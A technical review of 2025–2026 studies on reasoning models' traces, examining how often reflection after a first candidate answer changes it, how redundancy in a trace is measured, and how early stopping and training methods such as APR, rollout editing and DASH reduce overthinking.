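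Four people checked 426 candidates from 100 randomly chosen traces. They agreed that the line contained a candidate answer in 94.1% of cases, and that the extractor had recorded it in the right form in 94.0%. The results were stable across two extractor models and two prompts. This is much better validation than either founding study reported. However, the four people saw only the candidates the extractor had found, so their check doesn't measure how many it missed. If it missed an early candidate, some reflection would be counted as forward reasoning.

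The study covers eight open models and five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500 and 675 problems from OlympiadBench. Each model produced 3,427 traces. More than half of these come from the 60 AIME problems, with 32 traces per problem.

### Five kinds of transition

Marking each candidate as correct (T) or incorrect (F) gives five kinds of transition between neighbouring candidates. The seating problem, whose answer is 720, can illustrate all five. Suppose R1's trace consisted of the printed excerpts followed by two invented answers, in which R1 returns to 720 and then confirms it. The candidates would be 720, 240, 240, 480, 720 and 720.

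| Change | Transition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 720 to 240 | T→F | Loses a correct answer |
| 240 to 240 | F→F, same | Confirms a wrong answer |
| 240 to 480 | F→F, different | Swaps one wrong answer for another |
| 480 to 720 | F→T | Corrects the answer |
| 720 to 720 | T→T | Confirms a correct answer |

Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The table shows averages over the five sets from the paper's appendix. These averages imply slightly lower token shares, from 15% to 41%.

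| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Tokens to first answer | Tokens of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 7,900 | 2,633 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
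| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

The 2% figure understates how well reflections correct errors, because a reflection can correct an answer only when the answer is wrong, and most first answers are right. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 18.8% of the time and its final answer 15.3%, so its reflections removed nearly a fifth of its errors. R1-0528's reflections removed about a seventh. These are modest improvements for several thousand tokens of reflection.

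### Why fewer reflections does not mean less switching

Six of the eight models gave more candidate answers per trace on MATH500 than on the harder AIME 2024. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 on MATH500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024, and Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 and 3.9. These counts leave out approaches abandoned before the first candidate answer, which are classed as forward reasoning, so, like Chen and colleagues' solution counts, they don't show that models switch less on hard problems. Qwen3-8B wrote 10,723 tokens before its first candidate on AIME 2024 and 2,522 on MATH500, including any approaches it had dropped.

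Qwen3-8B wrote more after its first answer on the harder problems, averaging 3,676 tokens of reflection on AIME 2024 and 2,345 on MATH500. The AIME traces also contained fewer candidate answers, so each reflection was nearly three times as long as on MATH500.

### Training on traces cut after one to six answers

If reflections rarely change an answer, leaving them out of the training data should do little harm. The researchers tested this by cutting traces at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two conventional models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each version. Every version had the same total number of tokens, so those with shorter traces included more traces.

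The models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and reflection after the first answer accounted for only 0.3, even though the models trained on the sixth-answer traces wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response. Both groups used about the same number of tokens to reach a first answer.

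So learning from the reflections improved the models' first attempts. The researchers suggest that reflections show a model a wider range of approaches to a problem. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, and traces with six answers also differ from traces with one in other ways. In a repeat with traces from DeepSeek-R1, the total gain was 3.8 points. Reflections contributed 1.15 points and first answers contributed the rest, which is still most of the gain but no longer nearly all of it.

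Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. After this stage of training, first answers improved by 7.7 points in an open 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in an open 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflections grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

They also tried to teach correction directly. For each of 6,000 problems, they collected one Qwen3-8B trace with at least one F→T reflection and one whose reflections were all T→T. They then built five training sets, using the corrective trace for between 0% and 100% of the problems. Accuracy showed no trend across the sets and differed by at most 1.7 points for either model. The chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. However, a corrective trace needed only one F→T reflection, and the rest could have been confirmations, so the five sets may have been more alike than the percentages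 suggest.

These results don't conflict with Chen and colleagues' success in training on shortened responses. Chen and colleagues shortened the output of a model that could already reason at length, whereas the models here were learning to reason from the traces. A developer could reasonably keep reflections in the training data and still stop the trained model's reasoning early.

### Stopping at the first answer

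The researchers tested early stopping on Qwen3-8B. A small detector checks each line as the model writes it and ends the trace when a candidate answer appears. In the full version, a second small model first predicts from the question whether reflection is likely to correct an answer. If so, the detector lets the trace run until the third candidate. The table lists these versions alongside the accuracy of the first answers in the ordinary traces.

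| Test set | Full trace | First answer in ordinary traces | Stopped at first answer | Stopped at first or third | Tokens saved by the last method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.6% | 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 21.7% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 34.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 72.7% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 19.1% |
| MATH500 | 97.4% | 92.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 37.6% |
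| Average | 84.7% | 81.2% | 80.9% | 81.8% | 24.5% |

The full version saved 24.5% of the tokens and lost 2.9 points of accuracy. Always stopping at the first answer saved 29.9% and lost 3.8 points. Stopping at the first answer on a random 82% of the problems would also save about 24.5% and would lose about 3.1 points, so predicting which questions need reflection adds little.

The average accuracy after stopping (80.9%) is close to the average accuracy of first answers in the ordinary traces (81.2%), which supports the study's account of what reflections contribute. The two figures match much less closely on individual datasets. On AIME 2024, first answers were only 0.4 points less accurate than final ones, but stopping lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The detector may sometimes stop at a number that isn't yet an answer.

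On OlympiadBench and MATH500, stopping at the first answer reduced accuracy less than the ordinary traces suggest. Extraction errors could explain the difference. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the trace appears to begin with a wrong answer and correct it later, which makes reflections look more useful than they are. An error rate of about 6% could account for much of a five-point gap. Even so, stopping at the first answer raised the share of wrong answers on MATH500 from 2.6% to 5.6%. Whether halving the tokens justifies that increase depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

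### Whether checking is useless

The study's findings about reflections don't cover the checks a model makes on the way to its first answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines those local checks. When a check explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%, and the share of steps that led to the correct final answer rose from 5% to 20%. A model that checks its steps well will have better first answers and fewer errors left for reflections to correct.

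Most rechecks of intermediate results also just confirm them. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether each recheck by Qwen3-8B had revealed a mistake. Between 85% and 95% had not, depending on the dataset. The remaining 5% to 15% is well above the 2% of reflections that correct a final answer, as one would expect if models catch errors more easily soon after making them.

Checking may also be more useful when the model can test its work against something outside the trace. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studies ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. After completing a candidate solution, they checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, the error was real 92.7% of the time, and the agents repaired about half of the errors they detected. The checks also missed many errors, and simply cutting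 checks would not help the agents catch those errors or repair more of the ones they detect.

### Whether later solutions do harm

In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that the first solution is usually the best, because later solutions turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. They tested five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 15.5% of outcomes went from right to wrong, 5.4% from wrong to right, and 79.1% from wrong to wrong.

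These percentages exclude responses in which every answer was right, so they aren't comparable with the shares in the October 2025 study. The paper also reports that later solutions mislead the model in up to 21.2% of cases, but this too is a share of only the responses with at least one wrong answer. When the model gets every answer right in most responses, the share of right first answers that it later replaces with wrong ones must be smaller.

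A little arithmetic makes the two studies comparable. Jiang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 61.1% on AIME 2025. If the later solutions decide the final answer, the model's first answers must have been right about 65% of the time. It then changed about one in ten of those right answers to wrong ones and corrected about one in sixteen of the wrong ones, for a net loss of roughly four percentage points. The October 2025 study found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same exam. In both studies, then, a wrong first answer to an AIME problem usually stays wrong, but the results differ on how often a right one becomes wrong.

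Response length might explain some of the disagreement. Qwen3-8B's responses averaged 12,490 tokens in Jiang and colleagues' experiments and 22,998 in the other study, where the model was also almost ten points more accurate. If a length limit cut off some responses in Jiang and colleagues' experiments after a correct first answer, those responses could have counted as spoiled.

Jiang and colleagues also report that their own stopping method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 61.1% to 63.3% with half the tokens. Over three runs of 30 problems, that is two more correct answers out of 90. The result doesn't test stopping at the first solution, because the method also changes how the model writes that solution and stops only after repeated probes agree on an answer.

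### TRACE: drawing the answers as a graph

A list of transitions shows whether each answer replaced the one before it, but not whether the model was returning to an answer it had dropped earlier. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, also from October 2025, introduces a method called TRACE that records this. (It is a different work from *TRACES*.)

TRACE first divides a trace into sub-thoughts. A sub-thought must make sense on its own, form a complete logical step from intention to conclusion, and state a proposed answer to the question. The segmenter is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, which looks for marker words but must not cut at every one. It also labels the role of each sub-thought:

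- **Initial:** the first attempt.
- **Verification:** confirms the sub-thought just before it.
- **Correction:** changes the sub-thought just before it.
- **Backtrack:** gives up the current line and returns to an earlier sub-thought.
- **Branching out:** tries another method.
- **Sidetrack:** wanders into side information.
- **Final:** delivers the answer.

In one GSM8K problem, a doctor has nine hours at a clinic. He must spend 20 minutes with each of nine inpatients and 30 minutes on each of ten appointments. The task is to find how many hours remain, and the answer is 1. TRACE divides the response of Qwen3-235B, the largest model in the study, as follows.

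| Sub-thought | What the model does | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds 180 and 300 minutes, gets 8 hours, subtracts from 9 | 1 | Initial |
| 1 | Repeats the same sums | 1 | Verification |
| 2 | Wonders whether the nine hours include breaks | 1 | Sidetrack |
| 3 | Rechecks the conversion to hours and concludes | 1 | Final |

The first sub-thought contains the words "Wait, so he spends 8 hours", and splitting on keywords would have started a new sub-thought there. The segmenter correctly didn't, since the model was only finishing its subtraction. However, the segmenter's prompt also includes the correct answer, so it might read that answer into a sub-thought that doesn't clearly state it and place the first correct answer too early.

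TRACE then draws a graph in which each node is a distinct answer and each arrow is a move from one sub-thought to the next. The graph for the doctor problem has a single node, and verification appears as a loop from the node to itself. A correction adds a new node to the right. When a model backtracks and then finds a new answer, the new node goes one row higher.

The graph therefore separates excess checking, where the model loops repeatedly on one answer, from excess exploration, where it keeps adding nodes and backtracking after it has found a good answer. But the graph doesn't distinguish a recheck by the same method from a check by a new one, because TRACE relabels "branching out" as verification if the answer stays the same and as correction if it changes. Chen and colleagues designed their process efficiency metric to capture this difference.

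### Explorers and late landers

To find typical patterns, the researchers grouped the graphs by task, difficulty and number of distinct answers. They overlaid the graphs in each group, removed the rare nodes and arrows, and marked how often each remaining node held the correct answer. They applied this method to four models and found two patterns in traces with at least three distinct answers.

Qwen3-235B follows a pattern called Explorer, in which the correct answer can appear at almost any node, and the model often moves on from it and backtracks. The other three models (Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1) follow a pattern called Late Landing, in which early answers are almost always wrong, the last new answer is usually right, and the model then confirms it repeatedly.

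Late Landing need not contradict the finding that first answers are usually right, because the two describe different traces. In a trace with three or more distinct answers, the model changed its answer at least twice, so the first was unlikely to be right. The tasks also differ. TRACE's main example is date arithmetic, such as finding the date 3,674 days after 26 February 1068.

The contrast between the patterns may partly reflect accuracy. On these date questions, Qwen3-32B was right 83.8% of the time and Qwen3-235B 52.9%. A model that is right more often will tend to have the right answer at its last node more often. The researchers believe the patterns are characteristic of the models, because they also appear on other tasks. With only one Explorer among four models, it is hard to say what makes a model explore.

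### Measuring the return on each sub-thought

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* also replaces its length-based definition of overthinking. The researchers cut each trace after the first sub-thought, the second and so on, made the model answer from what it had written so far, and plotted accuracy against the number of sub-thoughts. Overthinking begins where the return on further thought falls below a threshold $\epsilon$:

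$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{Performance}}{\Delta\,\text{Thought}} < \epsilon$$

where $\Delta\,\text{Thought}$ is usually one sub-thought. This definition doesn't treat everything after the first correct answer as waste, because a check that raises the chance of a correct final answer counts as useful.

On the date questions, the cut-off for both models was the eighth sub-thought. For Qwen3-32B, one more sub-thought raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 85.1%. For Qwen3-235B, it lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.1%, and accuracy fell to 52.9% by the end of the full trace. The Explorer's extra text therefore reduced accuracy as well as making the trace longer. But the researchers chose the thresholds after looking at the curves, and used a different one for each model (0 for Qwen3-235B and 1 for Qwen3-32B). The definition also applies to an average over many traces, so it can't be used to locate where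 overthinking began in any one of them.

Plotting the curve requires the correct answers, which aren't available when a model is in use. The researchers therefore tried stopping a trace once the model had confirmed the same answer a set number of times in a row.

| Model | Stopping rule | Accuracy, before → after | Average words, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Two confirmations | 52.9% → 62.2% | 2,722 → 1,315 |
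| Qwen3-32B | Two confirmations | 83.8% → 68.9% | 4,000 → 1,874 |
| Qwen3-32B | Three confirmations | 83.8% → 80.2% | 4,000 → 2,463 |

For Qwen3-235B, also stopping when the model backtracked to an earlier answer reduced the average to 1,100 words without losing accuracy. For Qwen3-32B, however, stopping after two confirmations lowered accuracy by 15 points, so the model must often have confirmed a wrong answer twice before correcting it. Later attempts changed the outcome far more often on these questions than in the mathematics traces, and a rule tuned on one kind of problem could substantially reduce accuracy on another. Studies in 2026 looked for the point after which the answer no longer changes.

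## 2026: where redundant checking begins

The redundant share of a trace depends on where one starts counting. Chen and colleagues start after the first correct answer, as their outcome efficiency metric requires. Studies published in 2026 instead started either where the model's final answer first appears, whether or not it is correct, or at the earliest point where the model would answer correctly if forced to stop.

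### Three boundaries on one trace

The correct answer to the seating problem is 720. An invented 1,000-token trace for this problem, which ends with a wrong answer, shows how far apart these boundaries can be. The last column gives the answer the model would write if it had to stop reasoning at the end of each stretch and answer immediately.

| Tokens | What the model does | Answer stated | Answer if cut here |
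|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Restates the problem and decides to treat the three friends as one block | None | 720 |
| 101–400 | Works out 5! × 3! | 720 | 720 |
| 401–700 | Fixes Pierre's seat and miscounts | 240 | 240 |
| 701–1,000 | Repeats the second calculation and answers | 240 | 240 |

| Boundary | Position | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | Token 400 | 60% |
| First appearance of the model's final answer | Token 700 | 30% |
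| Earliest prefix from which the right answer can be recovered | Token 100 | 90% |

The 60% figure includes the mistaken reasoning that led the model to abandon its correct answer. The 30% figure includes only the repetition at the end. The 90% figure also includes the original derivation as redundant, because the model could have done that multiplication without writing it out.

If the model had instead returned to 720 in the last stretch, the first two boundaries would both be at token 400 and give 60%. If it had never considered 720, the only boundary would be the first appearance of its final answer.

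### The anchor and the answer-stable tail

In February 2026, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, proposed starting from the model's own final answer. They split the trace into sentences and look for the first one that contains that answer. The end of this sentence is the reasoning anchor, and the text from there to the end of the trace is the answer-stable tail. The redundancy ratio is the tail's share of the trace:

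$$\rho = \frac{T_{\text{think}} - t_{\text{anc}}}{T_{\text{think}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{think}}$ is the length of the trace in tokens and $t_{\text{anc}}$ is the position of the anchor.

Despite its name, the tail is not always stable. In a trace that goes from 720 to 240 and back to 720, the anchor is at the first 720, so the tail contains two changes of answer. Chang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash find the first complete answer in MATH500 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. That answer matched the final one in 95.78% of cases, regardless of the problem's difficulty. This result covers only one small model and one set of problems, but it agrees with the October 2025 finding that over 90% of reflections leave the answer unchanged.

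This model's tail averaged about 1,080 tokens on MATH500 and changed the answer in the remaining 4% of cases, so the model wrote roughly 26,000 tokens of checking for each answer it changed. Some of those changes will have made the answer worse.

The anchor is hard to find because the number that turns out to be the answer may appear earlier for other reasons, for example in the problem statement. Chang and colleagues tried two methods. One is a rule that places the anchor at the earliest sentence containing an expression mathematically equal to the final answer, provided that the sentence also contains a conclusion word such as "therefore" or "so", or the next one contains a checking word such as "wait" or "verify". If no sentence qualifies, the rule puts the anchor at the end of the trace and counts no redundancy. The rule can place the anchor too early, since its conclusion list includes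 phrases as common as "it is" and "we have", and an intermediate value can happen to equal the answer.

The second method is a locator, a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 12,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3 Flash. On 500 manually verified traces, it picked exactly the right sentence 66.4% of the time. In 80.1% of the misses, its choice was only slightly before or after the right one, so the anchor was seriously misplaced in about 7% of traces. The two methods gave similar average redundancy on each dataset, but they may still disagree on individual traces. The locator tended to place anchors later on AIME.

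### Redundancy in wrong answers

For the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tail made up 39.8% of the trace in correct responses and 42.5% in incorrect ones, averaged over six datasets. A measure that starts at the first correct answer couldn't have produced this comparison, because a wrong response may not contain a correct answer. With the anchor, researchers can see that a model that settles on a wrong answer spends about the same share of its trace confirming it as it would for a right one. Chang and colleagues conclude that this checking is built into how the model reasons and is not a by-product of having solved the problem.

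The figures support that conclusion, but "redundant" means different things in the two groups. Correct answers didn't need another check, while wrong answers did, and removing the checks on wrong answers does no harm only because they failed to find the error.

These figures also leave out the longest traces. Chang and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and a trace cut off at that limit has no final answer to set the anchor. For unfinished traces that already contained the correct answer, they measured from that answer instead, and the redundancy ratio averaged 60.9%. Among finished traces, the tail is 53.9% of Qwen3-8B's text on AIME 2024. In the October 2025 study, which allowed much longer responses, the text after the same model's first answer was only about a quarter of the trace. On MATH500, where fewer traces reach the limit, the two studies are closer, at 56% and 48%. The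 gap on AIME is most likely because only the easier problems produced traces short enough to count.

Chang and colleagues distinguish process verification, which checks intermediate steps before the model has a complete answer, from outcome verification, which rechecks a conclusion the model has already reached. They find that outcome verification makes up most of the tail, though they don't claim that all checking is useless. The distinction is useful, but it depends on both when a check happens and what it examines. In the robe trace, R1's first recheck comes after it has answered 3, so it would count as outcome verification, but it re-examines an intermediate step, the meaning of "half that much".

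### How early the answer can be recovered

*How Much Thinking is Enough?*, from May 2026, uses the earliest boundary. The researchers took 1,880 correct traces from four models, cut each trace after its first step, its second and so on, and made the model answer immediately after each cut. The first cut that produces the right answer is the critical point $k^*$, and the redundancy of a trace with $N$ steps is $1-k^*/N$. They repeated the measurement with a conventional model, GPT-4o mini, as an outside judge that saw the problem and the partial trace.

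| Model | GSM8K, own answer | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH500, own answer | MATH500, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

The median critical point, measured by the model's own answer, was the first step in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Redundancy fell as MATH500 problems got harder, from 71.5% at level 1 to 58.9% at level 5 for R1, and from 73.1% to 46.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

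Two of the paper's examples, both from R1, show what such a figure can mean. In the first, the domain of $\log x^2$ is $x<a$ or $x>b$, and the task is to find $a+b$. R1 solved this in its first step, finding that $x$ can be anything except 0, so $a$ and $b$ are both 0. It then wrote 85 more steps, in which it rederived the result in a dozen ways, considered whether "log" meant the natural logarithm, and considered reading the expression as $\log_x 2$. Few readers would dispute that the trace is 98.8% redundant.

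The other example is a 141-step trace about seating people in a circle with some of them kept apart. Its redundancy is even higher, at 99.3%, but its first step only sets up the calculation, which the judge then completed itself. The high redundancy here means that a capable reader could finish from the set-up, not that R1 had already finished.

The same ambiguity affects the averages. The cuts start after the first step, so a problem that the model could answer with no reasoning still gets a critical point of 1. The paper attributes the 60-point gap on MATH500 between Qwen3's own answers and the judge's to Qwen3's affinity with its own style of trace. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 could often solve these problems from the question alone, while GPT-4o mini needed more of the trace.

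The paper's second argument is weaker. When the researchers deleted a single step from a complete trace, the answer stayed the same in more than 90% of cases. But the remaining text usually includes later steps that state the answer, so the test would give this result even if the deleted step had been essential to finding it.

### When further reasoning loses the answer

After the first cut that produces a right answer, later cuts may produce wrong ones. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied these cases in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They too cut the trace at every step, but they include the empty trace and responses whose final answer is wrong. To get an answer at each cut, they append the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and let the model continue.

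Any reasoning after the first correct cut counts as overthinking. It is verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if the final answer is wrong. Across five models and six benchmarks of questions about images, harmful overthinking occurred on an average of about 10% of all questions. The rate was higher on the two text benchmarks tested.

| Benchmark | Model | Right with no trace | Right at the end | Right at some cut | Right at some cut, wrong at the end |
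|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen3 | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| GPQA | InternS1 | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2025 | InternS1 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Caldarella and colleagues emphasise that perfect stopping would raise Qwen3's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 58.3% to 91.7%. That gain is the harmful rate stated another way, so it isn't separate evidence of harm. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

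The main difficulty is that a right answer at a cut may be a lucky guess. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guessed independently at just four cuts would be right at least once 68% of the time. Qwen3's GPQA traces average 125 steps, with a cut at each one. The researchers reply that harmful overthinking is more common on questions without answer options (24% of solved questions, against 11% for multiple choice), where a lucky guess is less likely. This is a good argument against pure chance, and on AIME, where the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, chance could explain very little. But a model partway through a problem can have a few plausible answers and give the right one at some cuts without having settled on it.

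In Jiang and colleagues' data on stated answers, Qwen3-8B replaced about one in ten of its right first answers on AIME 2025 with wrong ones. By the forced-answer method, 36% of the Qwen3 traces that were right at some cut ended up wrong. The two studies used different settings and may have used different sizes of Qwen3, but many of the "lost" answers were probably ones the model never wrote down.

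Models do sometimes abandon a correct answer. In one printed example, a model is asked what would happen to other species if gulls disappeared. It first answers correctly that krill would decrease, then changes its answer to herring, although it explains that herring would increase. Another language model classified the errors in 4,842 harmful traces from the image benchmarks. For every model and benchmark, the most common error was a misread image or an unsupported change of conclusion, rather than a calculation mistake.

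Caldarella and colleagues also report that the chance of still being right falls quickly after the first correct cut, to about 20% after 100 further steps. Part of this fall must be a selection effect. A model stops soon after solving an easy problem, so the traces that run for another 100 steps come mostly from problems the model struggled with.

### Using the boundaries in training

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard method for training reasoning models, samples several responses to a problem and makes the model more likely to write those that score above the group's average. Every token in a response receives the same credit, so when a correct response contains six needless rechecks, training reinforces the rechecks along with the derivation.

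Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, found signs that reinforcement learning can encourage redundant checking in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Successful responses repeated their answer more often than unsuccessful responses to the same problem. As training continued, words that signal checking became more frequent both before and after the first correct answer. If extra checking is even slightly more common in successful responses, training that gives every token equal credit can reinforce it.

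**Penalising the tail.** Chang and colleagues replace the usual reward with

$$R = \mathbb{I}(\hat{y}=y^*)\,(1-\beta L)$$

where the first factor is 1 if the final answer $\hat{y}$ equals the correct answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise, $L$ is the length of the tail in tokens, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.0002$, a correct response with a 1,000-token tail earns 0.8 instead of 1. Wrong responses earn 0 whatever their length, because a negative reward would make a finished wrong answer worse than one that ran out of room. This has an odd consequence. The penalty applies only when the final answer is correct, and then the anchor is simply the first appearance of the correct answer. The separation of redundancy from correctness, which is the paper's main conceptual contribution, plays no part in its training.

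The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model used 52.8% fewer tokens over five mathematics sets, and its average accuracy rose from 44.7% to 52.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, tokens fell by 56.7% and accuracy rose from 55.2% to 61.6%. (The paper's "16.3%" and "11.5%" improvements are relative to the starting accuracy.)

Much of the accuracy gain seems to come from fitting responses within the 8,192-token limit. On AIME 2024, 351 of the smaller model's 480 original responses hit the limit, and training raised accuracy from 19.2% to 29.0%. On MATH500, only 525 of 8,000 hit it, and accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.7%. On average over four datasets, 23.2% of the unfinished traces already contained the correct answer.

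On MATH500, about three-quarters of the reduction in the smaller model's traces came from the tail, so the penalty mostly cut what it was meant to cut. But it isn't clear that targeting the tail is necessary. DLER, a model trained with a plain length limit, was about three points more accurate than the APR model at both sizes and used only 2% to 3% more tokens. At the smaller size, DLER was more accurate even though its tails took up 23.0% of the trace, against 14.2% for APR. The models were trained differently, so this is only a rough comparison.

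Wei and colleagues first find the earliest sentence where a program can extract an answer and confirm that it is correct. That answer may come from an unfinished calculation or a provisional remark, so some of the reasoning after it may still be useful. Starting with that sentence, they append a final-answer cue after each sentence until the model closes its reasoning with the same correct answer. They cut the reasoning there, regenerate the final response and train the model to prefer the edited version to the original. They exclude the opening that both versions share from the penalty on the original, so that training doesn't discourage the reasoning that found the answer.

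The procedure produced a usable edit for 87.2% of sampled responses. The table compares the original and trained models, with results averaged over GPQA Diamond, a set of programming problems and three years of AIME.

| Model | Thinking tokens kept | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1% | 71.8% → 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.7% | 63.6% → 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 75.3% | 80.8% → 79.8% |

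Ordinary GRPO on the same training problems reduced token use by 1.8% to 9.2% and was slightly less accurate than the edited training for all three models. The edited training saved less on programming, between 8% and 17%, as one might expect from training only on mathematics.

DASH, the method introduced in *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026), finds the candidate answers in a trace and credits each stretch between them separately, instead of choosing a single boundary. A stretch that ends in a correct answer gets positive credit, which shrinks with repeated confirmation, while one that ends in a wrong answer gets negative credit, which becomes more negative towards its end. On the invented trace, the first 400 tokens would get a little positive credit and the remaining 600 would get negative credit. If the model had returned to 720 in its last stretch, that stretch would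 have received positive credit as a correction, whereas a penalty on everything after the first correct answer would have discouraged it.

DASH produced modest gains. It raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia on four mathematics sets from 57.0% to 57.5% when added to GRPO, and from 58.1% to 59.5% when added to a variant called DR-GRPO. A 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model gained more, from 45.4% to 49.5%.

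The AIME 2025 results are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 4.7 points over the untrained model, which would mean 50.8% accuracy, but their results table has no DASH score that high. In the table, DASH raises GRPO's accuracy from 45.4% to 47.2% and lowers DR-GRPO's from 50.3% to 47.5%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so neither change is strong evidence. They also describe DASH's reasoning as longer but more productive than GRPO's, so better-placed credit doesn't necessarily produce shorter traces.

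### Whether the model could have known to stop

The hindsight objection to Chen and colleagues' 92% figure applies to all three boundaries, because each depends on information the model lacks while writing. Locating the first correct answer or the earliest recoverable one requires the answer key. Locating the anchor requires the final answer, which is available only once the trace is finished.

A theorem in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* unintentionally shows how much depends on what the model knows. The theorem treats reasoning as a series of attempts, each of which succeeds with probability $p$. A problem needs $K$ successes, and the reward depends only on whether the model has them when it stops. The paper proves that no policy with a finite average length is optimal, because further attempts can only raise the chance of success. It concludes that any reward that ignores length makes overthinking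 optimal.

But this follows only if the model can't tell whether its attempts have succeeded. If it can, it can stop at the $K$-th success, after $K/p$ attempts on average, and always be right. With $K=3$ and $p=0.5$, that takes six attempts on average. The proof compares each policy with one that continues until it has enough successes, which requires this knowledge. A reward for correctness alone therefore gives a model a reason to continue while it is unsure whether it has finished, but no reason to prefer continuing or stopping once it knows it has. The theorem also assumes that further reasoning can't undo progress, which the gull example contradicts.

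It is hard to tell from the text when a model should stop, as tests of simple stopping rules show. The same paper tests a rule that stops R1 as soon as two consecutive steps end with the same number. On MATH500, this cut the number of words by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often restates an intermediate value before it finishes the calculation. Caldarella and colleagues tried a better rule, which stops once the model's forced answer has stayed the same for several steps. Requiring five steps halved the average length on the image benchmarks and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Requiring two cut the length by 70% and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. These losses are small, but stopping with the answer key would raise accuracy by ten points.

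The researchers also report that the five-step rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. This is hard to reconcile with their definitions. Accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of questions the model got right at some cut, and that sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7%. A shortened trace can't contain more correct cuts than the full one, so the two rows must come from different samples or calculations.

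The objection applies most strongly to the earliest recoverable answer, because at that point the model may not have stated an answer, and nothing in the trace indicates that it should stop. It applies less to the anchor. If the first complete answer is also the final one in about 96% of traces, a developer can adopt the rule "stop at the first complete answer" in advance, without an answer key. The rule can lower accuracy by preventing the few later changes that would have helped, or through mistakes in recognising a complete answer. In the October 2025 test on Qwen3-8B, it lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

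The training results are the best reply to the objection. Chang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues use the answer key to train their models, but the trained models stop earlier without it at test time, with little or no loss of accuracy. The problem and the trace must therefore contain usable information about when to stop. For the 7-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH500, 61% of a correct trace is redundant by the earliest-prefix measure, and APR training shortened responses by 54% while accuracy rose. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the same measure gives about 91% on MATH500 and GSM8K, but edited training saved only about 25% without the answer key at test time. Part of that gap comes from the harder benchmarks used to test the edited training, and a stronger method might save more. Until one does, the 91% is an estimate of how much text an observer with the answer key could remove.

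## September 2025 to October 2026: whether abandoning thoughts causes failure

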